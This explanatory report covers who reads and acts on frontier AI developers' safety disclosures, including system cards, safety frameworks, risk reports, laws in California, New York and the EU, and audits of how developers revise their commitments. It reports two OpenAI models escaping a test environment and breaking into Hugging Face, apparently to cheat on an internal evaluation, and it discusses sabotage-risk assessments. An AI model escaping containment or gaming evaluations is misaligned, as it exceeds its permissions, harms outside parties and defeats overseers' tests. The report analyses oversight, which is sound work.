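# Who reads and acts on frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

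## What do frontier AI developers publish about safety, and who is meant to use it?

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They publish documents describing which dangers they test their models for, what the tests showed, how much risk they think remains, and what has gone wrong. They began publishing these voluntarily. California has required some of them since January 2026, New York will from January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers similar topics.

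The two American laws mostly require disclosure. A developer must publish a safety plan and follow it. The laws list the topics the plan must cover, but the developer decides at what level a capability counts as dangerous and how strong the safeguards must be. This approach relies on someone outside the company to read the plan, notice when it is weak or when the company departs from it, and act.

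### Four kinds of document

A **safety framework** is a developer's standing document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The developer applies it to every model and revises it from time to time. It usually centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI acted on such a promise when it paused some internal work on Astra, then an unreleased model, over its capacity for cyberattacks, until stronger security controls were in place.

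A **system card** (some developers call it a model card) is published with a particular model and describes its test results and safeguards. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described tests in which an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. A card mostly records what the developer has already done, so it commits the company to little. It is useful to outsiders because they can compare it with the framework.

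In a **risk report**, a developer periodically argues how much risk its models pose overall. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might, of their own accord, sabotage the company's work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. It judged that risk to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic states the premises behind this claim, so readers can challenge them.

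An **incident report** is a developer's account of something that went wrong, published or sent to an authority. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The public learned of OpenAI's part from the company's own disclosure. Incident reports usually make no commitments beyond promised fixes.

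### What the laws make public, and what they keep back

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its duties fall on anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most heavily on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

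A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as foreseeable and material risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The statute does not set the thresholds or specify how strong safeguards must be. The developer may also change the framework, but must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

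Developers publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow.

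Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to it. Both kinds of filing are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public instead gets an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

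SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody does not obviously qualify. SB 53 therefore gives outside readers fairly little information, beyond the framework's general description, about what happens inside a company before a release, which is where the Hugging Face affair arose.

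New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes them as identical, but there is a small difference in wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them, and a court might one day treat that difference as meaningful.

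New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, funds it by charging the large developers, and requires each of them to file a disclosure statement every two years. The office may write further rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California gives its emergency office no comparable power to expand what developers must publish.

In the EU, the first reader is the regulator. Under the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and a full report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it files an interim one and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The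 model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the Office can interpret the results for itself, and no American law has a similar requirement.

Signatories promise the European public much less. They publish summarised versions of the framework and the model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove commercially sensitive material. Joining is voluntary, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer that doesn't join must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act sets fines for failing to do so.

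| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Act's duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Open to the public | Framework; transparency report with each model | The same | Summaries, where necessary |
| Authority only | Internal-use risk summaries; incident reports | The same | Full framework; full model report; incident reports |
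| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours on the same condition | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act) |
| Who may enforce | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for registration failures | European Commission |

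In California and New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so a court can enforce what was a voluntary promise. Only a public official can bring the case, because California reserves the civil action to its attorney general and New York's act expressly creates no private right to sue. A customer, rival or research group that finds a broken promise can publish the finding or send it to the attorney general, but has no other recourse under these two statutes. The penalties are also small relative to the size of the companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not mention them.

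### Who the readers are supposed to be

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), with co-authors at Google DeepMind and several universities and institutes, proposed that developers report safety information to three groups: government bodies, other developers, and independent experts in fields such as biosecurity. Only governments would receive details of training and deployment. All three groups would receive information about risks and safeguards, but a developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own. Governments would need to keep secrets, understand the technical material, have legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to use it. Kolt and colleagues considered this combination new and said governments would have to develop it.

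Bommasani, Singer and colleagues made the argument that led to SB 53 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at Newsom's request. They argued that transparency would help a wider audience of consumers, the public and future policymakers make better-informed decisions. Their slogan was "trust but verify", and they wanted verification to come from third-party evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reporting as well as from publication. The legislature adopted much of this, but not the annual outside audits that were to begin in 2030 under an earlier draft, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In Europe, disclosures are also meant for customers that build products on a model. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists support for these "downstream" companies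 among the Code's obligations.

Neither American statute gives anyone the job of reading the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish. California's emergency office "shall review" the incident reports that developers file, and New York's office has the same duty. An attorney general enforcing the law will presumably have to read the published documents at some point, but may well wait until someone else points out a problem. Scrutiny of these documents therefore depends on volunteers and on people with some other reason to read them, such as a story to write or money at stake.

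That dependence would matter more if a federal disclosure rule displaced the state laws. The National Law Review noted that Hochul first signed the RAISE Act only days after President Trump signed a December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation. The order directed the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If a federal standard kept the duty to publish but dropped either the confidential filings or developers' liability for breaking their own frameworks, outside readers would be almost the only check on developers.

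OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. But in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to go beyond reporting and require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these rules would also raise costs for OpenAI's smaller competitors, but might still be needed.

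### From reading to response

Outsiders can use a published document to restrain a developer only if someone reads it and understands what it commits the company to and what it leaves out. They then have to compare it with something else, usually an earlier promise or a rival's document, because a test result alone rarely shows whether a company behaved well. Finally, someone has to act, and the developer has to respond. A watchdog group completed most of these steps in its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, which compared the model's release with OpenAI's own framework.

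The chain can break at any link, and the early links are hard to observe. Few people announce that they have read a system card, and fewer that they have understood it. Evidence about readership is easier to sort by what leaves a trace, on a scale of four rungs:

1. **Read.** Somebody outside the company went through the document, and there is some sign of it, such as detailed notes or a summary that could not have come from the press release.
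2. **Cited.** An article, paper, bill or court filing names the document.
3. **Acted on.** Somebody made a demand, price, purchase, rule or legal claim that rests on what the document says or omits.
4. **Developer changed course.** The company ran a further test, delayed a release, corrected the document or made a material change to it, meaning an edit that alters what a commitment binds the company to do.

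A disclosure can reach a higher level of use without reaching the lower ones. People cite documents they have not read, and a developer may change course after a private email.

On the upper two rungs, it is also hard to tell whether an action would have happened without the document. Suppose a legislator calls a hearing after the Hugging Face break-in. The hearing follows OpenAI's disclosure, but another company was the victim, and the break-in might well have become public anyway. The disclosure should be credited only with what it added, for instance if the legislator's questions relied on a detail that only OpenAI could have supplied. Similarly, the incident itself is a simpler explanation for OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 than anything a reader wrote.

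There is little good evidence linking changes in developers' safety frameworks to outside critics, but the law has created two places where it could appear. California requires developers to publish a justification for every material change to a framework, and the European Commission's Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework or model report changed. A developer that revised its framework because of an outside critic could say so in either document, but it has no duty to, and it writes both itself.

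Writing a safety document can also make a developer more careful before any outsider reads it. Kolt and colleagues expected that developers who knew they would have to report their evaluation results would have a reason not to rush past them. SB 53 adds a legal motive, since a company that publishes a promise it cannot keep risks a penalty, though this also gives it a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. The pause on Astra may be an example, because the framework called for safeguards during development and no outside reader had to demand them. However, the pause came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, so under the attribution test it again cannot clearly be credited to the framework.

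A count of outside readers will not capture an effect of this kind. It will also leave out the developer's own staff, who can compare the published promise with practices that outsiders never see. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has.

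## How long, technical and checkable are the documents?

OpenAI published its first system card for a language model with GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Some cards are now as long as books. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages in November 2025 (dave-engineer.pages.dev, 2025). The card for Opus 4.6 had 212 pages in February 2026 (*Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026), the one for Opus 4.7 had 232 in April (allthings.how, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*), and the one for Opus 4.8 had 244 in May (*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table*, 2026). In June, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model released with two levels of safeguards, had 317 pages. The card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, was shorter, at 212 pages (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

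### Reading time

An adult reading at 238 words a minute, a common estimate for English non-fiction, would need about 4.3 hours to read the Fable 5.1 card. The card has 212 pages and about 392,000 characters, or roughly 290 words a page. A 200-page document with 450 words a page would take 6.3 hours, but real cards are less dense because charts, tables and white space take up much of the page.

The table below applies the same reading speed to other cards. Word counts for the Opus models are estimated at 290 words a page. Those for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are estimated from the length of the text, at about 6.4 characters a word including spaces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page without page numbers, and its word count includes material that OpenAI added after publication.

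| System card | Published | Pages | Words (approx.) | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 44,000 | 3.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 | 61,000 | 4.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 | 67,000 | 4.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 244 | 71,000 | 5.0 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 | 81,000 | 5.7 hours |
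| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 | 61,000 | 4.3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | web page | 39,000 | 2.7 hours |

These figures are rough. The estimates are a little high because the character counts include some headings and link addresses that readers skip. But 238 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and a reader who stops to compare a table with the one in the previous card will take much longer. The gap between the two companies is still real, and regular readers notice it. In *GPT 5.5*, a blog post on an earlier OpenAI card, Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" by comparison.

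Reading one card in an afternoon is manageable, but keeping up with new ones is harder. Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4.8 card on 28 May, the Fable 5 card on 9 June, the Claude Sonnet 5 card on 30 June and the Claude Opus 5 card on 24 July.

In September 2026 the two companies published at least three new cards, for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the last of which Anthropic (2026) lists on its transparency hub. The total was probably four, because Claude Opus 5.5 came out the same month and Anthropic says it publishes a card with each major release. OpenAI also added two appendices to the Astra card that month, one on the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and one on a line of always-on agents called dots. The Fable 5.1 and Astra cards alone take seven hours to read. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed another eight cards, addenda and updates in the autumn, on subjects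 from image generation to a classifier for child abuse material. Few of these will matter to someone who cares about catastrophic risk, but a reader has to open them to find out which ones do.

A card also depends on other documents. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) explained that a system card covers one new model and how that model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. Someone who starts with the card is therefore reading an update to an argument made elsewhere, such as in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In the Fable 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and referred readers to its August risk report for the reasons. The thresholds come from two more documents, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote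 to meet the Californian and European rules.

### What a reader must know to judge one result

Readers who skip the rest of a long document and go straight to the dangerous-capability tests can still find them hard to understand. The executive summary of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has one sentence on a test of whether the model can run an influence campaign on its own. The "helpful-only variant" of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test "appears saturated" and the targets were simulated rather than real people.

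A helpful-only variant is a version of the model without any safeguards, as Anthropic explains nine pages later. The score therefore describes what the underlying model can do, and the public version might refuse the same task. The summary gives neither the score nor the definition of Tier 2. The card's section on influence campaigns begins on page 79.

The reader also has to know that a test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong models from very strong ones. Saturation here could mean that the test was too easy, so reaching the Tier 2 range means little, or that the model is well past the threshold and the test can't show it. The simulated targets are also ambiguous, since a computer-played target may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. Results from people, or from a harder test, would help the reader choose between these interpretations.

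In the June card, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it treated the model as if it could and applied the matching protections. A reader can't tell from the word "inconclusive" whether Anthropic was equally cautious about the manipulation result.

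Claims in plain language can be just as hard to judge. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic concluded in June that Mythos 5 could not, but wrote that it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. It called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. A layperson can see that the conclusion depended on the difference between replacing a rare expert and helping one. But only someone who knows how such weapons programmes fail could say whether Anthropic applied that distinction correctly, and even they would need more detailed test results than a company would want to publish.

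### What a careful reader can verify

A reader can understand a claim and still be unable to check it. In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury audited 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury used a six-part reproducibility rubric to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to whatever the test required.

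The access problem also appears in later cards. OpenAI reported in September that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The claim is fairly precise, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the comparison without those tasks, even if the method is well described.

Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and its sample of 61 claims is small. A claim that outsiders cannot verify may still be true, so the 21% is best taken as a rough measure of how much a reader has to accept on trust. Some of that trust is unavoidable, because publishing a full set of bioweapons questions would help people who want to build such weapons, but this does not justify ambiguous wording.

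Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at whether documents cover the right topics. They reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of these names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Anyone who wants to compare two models must first work out which sections correspond. They also reviewed documents from five frontier developers, which differed widely in structure and emphasis. For example, xAI's document for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's for Llama 4 gave more room to environmental footprint and community governance.

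More than 90% of the 100 cards described the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's internal workings. Mamirov and colleagues wrote that several critical categories fell below 50%, but interpretability is the only one below 50% among the figures they give in the text. Most of these cards come from small developers with no legal duty to write them, so they indicate little about the frontier companies.

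In the second part of their study, Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system that searches for public documentation on a model and has three language models rate each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, with the majority deciding. They ran it on 50 models for less than $3. The leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored around 80%, and most others scored below 60%. Across all 50 models, the documentation lost the most points on deceptive behaviour.

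The two studies used different samples, but an 80% coverage score and a 21% rate of verifiable claims can both be right because they measure different things. A developer can get credit for coverage by writing something specific about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) without releasing enough for anyone to repeat the test. The coverage score also doesn't measure whether the statements are accurate, and a developer could raise it by adding to an already long document.

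Documents also change after people have read them. OpenAI edited the Astra card on three dates in September. It removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion, corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding it had misconfigured the test, and added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Anthropic corrected a more awkward error in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5. It had written that the only puzzles it trained on from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark were those in the public training set. It had also trained on the public test set, though the scores it reported came from a separate set of puzzles that it had not trained on.

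Both developers listed these edits in a change log, which is good practice, and an outsider could hardly have found the training error alone. But a journalist who read a card on the day of release may have relied on a sentence that no longer exists. Small edits can matter too. A few days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "all future models" to "all future frontier models" in a reference to a commitment about models above a certain capability. According to the change log, this restored the commitment's original wording. A reader could confirm that by opening the previous card.

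### Changes that developers don't mention

To check whether a developer kept its promises, readers need to know what those promises currently are. Developers revise their safety frameworks and usually publish some account of the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader would miss by relying on that account.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and every accompanying change log, announcement or marked-up copy. For the seven developers that had published at least two versions, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu recorded whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document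 or was new.

A change counted as material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly the company is bound
- what it will disclose
- what happens as a result

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was *announced*. If the account named the commitment or its general type, but left out the direction or substance, the change was *partially announced*. If the account did not identify it even by type, it was *silent*. The silent revision rate then has two forms:

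- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four were all from xAI, which published no account at all, so no rate can be calculated for them. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Developers fully announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, is 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, is 30% (118 of 392).

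About a third of all the changes make up the gap between the two rates. In these cases, a company wrote something like "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" and left the reader to find which requirements. Whether that counts as disclosure is debatable, but it shows a diligent reader where to look, so the lenient rate seems a fairer measure of what developers leave out. The strict rate is closer to what a busy reader will miss. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

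Longer accounts were not much better. The strict rate fell as the number of separate items rose (a rank correlation of -0.58) and was less strongly related to the number of words (-0.24). With only eight pairs, these correlations are suggestive at best. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes and had a strict rate of 86%, while OpenAI listed twelve for 42 and had a strict rate of 57%.

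Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to about 48%. The frameworks were therefore also growing, and a company might reasonably drop an old promise because a new one works better. The count cannot show whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

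Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Where a developer had given an account of its changes, 70% of weakenings went unmentioned on the strict reading, against 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings went unmentioned more often in seven of the eight pairs, by margins that ranged from tiny to very large. Google DeepMind, for example, had illustrated one of its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version referred only to "historical rates", with no number, while DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had once committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The new version kept only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentioned this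 change.

Zhu does not infer that anyone was hiding anything. The people who write a change log may simply describe the new material because they championed it. Either way, a reader who works from the current text alone will take the weaker promise for the original one, and a reader who relies on the announcement will get a somewhat flattering picture.

The new laws may not fix this. Neither the justification required in California nor the change log under Europe's code has to list every change, though Zhu thinks developers should have to list them all. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions finished before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five finished afterwards. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had no effect.

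The study's main weakness is that no human other than Zhu coded the changes. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. Claude models also carried out the later reliability checks, and disagreements were settled by Zhu, who had written the rules and held the hypothesis being tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied.

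When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether the developer had announced them, with an agreement score of about 0.6, below the 0.667 that the method's inventor recommends even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The two models' coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55% on the sample, compared with 58% under Zhu's, so the strict rate is uncertain by several percentage points. The lenient rate is more reliable here, since the coders agreed in 94% of cases on whether the developer had mentioned a change at all. Reassuringly, the checks also led Zhu to move 84 changes from silent to partially announced, in the developers' favour.

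There is no comparison group either. Perhaps banks and drug companies revise their public policies in the same way.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The best-known change was to its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge used to apply regardless of what competitors did. Outsiders will now find it hard to tell when it applies, because that depends on how Anthropic compares with its competitors.

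Zhu notes that Anthropic explained at length why it loosened commitments it had been making unilaterally. A reader of that explanation would have understood the main idea, but not necessarily the individual changes. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 and counted 86 material changes. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26.

By Zhu's coding, Anthropic fully announced 28 of the 86 changes, named only the general type of another 31, and did not identify the remaining 27. That makes 58 silent changes (67%) on the strict reading and 27 (31%) on the lenient one, both close to the average for all developers. One of the 27 removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need safeguards stronger than the baseline. Anthropic also did not identify a change that moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document.

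The list of capabilities could have been more useful to an outside reader than the pledge to pause. Anybody could have asked to see the list, while deciding whether a company should have paused requires judgment about safeguards and competitors.

Anthropic is also the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every change to the text. By Zhu's count, it has published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Zhu found five material changes in the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five, while the two written summaries Anthropic published with it omitted two of them, on the strict reading. But a redline marks a corrected comma and a dropped promise in the same way, so readers have to work out which changes matter.

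The compliance document that now contains the security-audit commitments has an itemised change log covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so readers cannot check the log against the earlier text.

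## Which independent researchers read the documents in full, and what do they find?

Only a few people outside the companies are known to read whole documents. The regular readers are the research group METR, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a watchdog called The Midas Project, and some academics and research organisations. Zach Stein-Perlman did similar work in 2025 through his website AI Lab Watch. These readers' criticism often depends on details that a skimmer would miss, such as the answer options in a staff survey or an admission on page 29.

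### The readers

METR, a non-profit funded largely by donations, tests what AI models can do on their own. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release. Unlike the other independent researchers, METR sees much unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it drafts with and without redactions. Anthropic (2025) then edited its own report in response to comments from METR and an internal team.

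METR continued this work in 2026, reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and then one section of the company's February risk report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists reviews of company risk assessments among its recent publications.

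Mowshowitz works alone and from public documents. He publishes on Substack, where readers can pay to subscribe. His *Anthropic Risk Report* goes claim by claim through the argument in Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026. He was glad that Anthropic had disclosed so much, but called the report "a rough one to fully get through".

Stein-Perlman also relied on what developers published. His main critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have all replaced their models several times since.

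The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the Watchtower, a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Zhu notes that the log includes edits the companies did not announce, but has no defined measure and no reported reliability checks. It is therefore better for finding a change than for estimating how common such changes are. The Midas Project's staff also ask the companies questions. Brittney Gallagher described the staff's findings in 2026, but did not say who pays for the work or how many people do it.

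Academics usually read many documents to answer one question, publish the answer and move on. Zhu's comparison of framework versions is an example, though Zhu also released the collected texts and scripts so others could continue the work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares recent model reports with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The research organisation Epoch AI has studied the biological tests in three developers' model cards.

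### Tests too weak for the conclusion

A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a valuable product. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But the pressure is a good reason for outsiders to check whether the tests support a reassuring conclusion.

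Stein-Perlman thought that developers' evaluation results usually did not support their safety conclusions. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives OpenAI's o3 model as an example. OpenAI had concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that threshold. It reported four biology tests. It described the first as close to saturation, and o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

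The model might still have been safe, because a novice with an excellent adviser can fail in a laboratory for many reasons that a written test does not measure. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had left out this part of the argument, so outsiders could not assess it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly found too little information to tell what a given score meant, except on automatically graded question sets, for which developers usually give example questions. Those sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

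METR had better access when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the model could not do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. Models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the survey was weak evidence because its answer options were too coarse. The most reassuring option was that Opus 4.6 was "unlikely", meaning less than 50% likely, to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Someone who put the chance at 45% would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

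METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic told staff that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next risk level, and headed the key table with a phrase about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could speed up dramatically without full automation if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction.

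METR also found a counting error. Five of the 16 participants had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and wrote in the risk report that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had still counted a missing answer as a no. The five initial answers were public in the Opus 4.6 system card, but METR found the miscount only because Anthropic answered its questions.

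METR began its formal review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May, more than two months after the report appeared. By then Anthropic had built a considerably stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, so it published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. METR (2026) recommended reading the first. As of 8 May, Anthropic had not yet made the correction.

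Anthropic did change the kind of evidence it used. Its August report introduced CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. An unreleased model, identified only as Model 2, solved 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. METR had asked for evidence beyond the survey, but it had suggested different measures, such as spending on AI research. Anthropic also had its own reasons to want a harder test, so it is unclear how much METR's criticism contributed.

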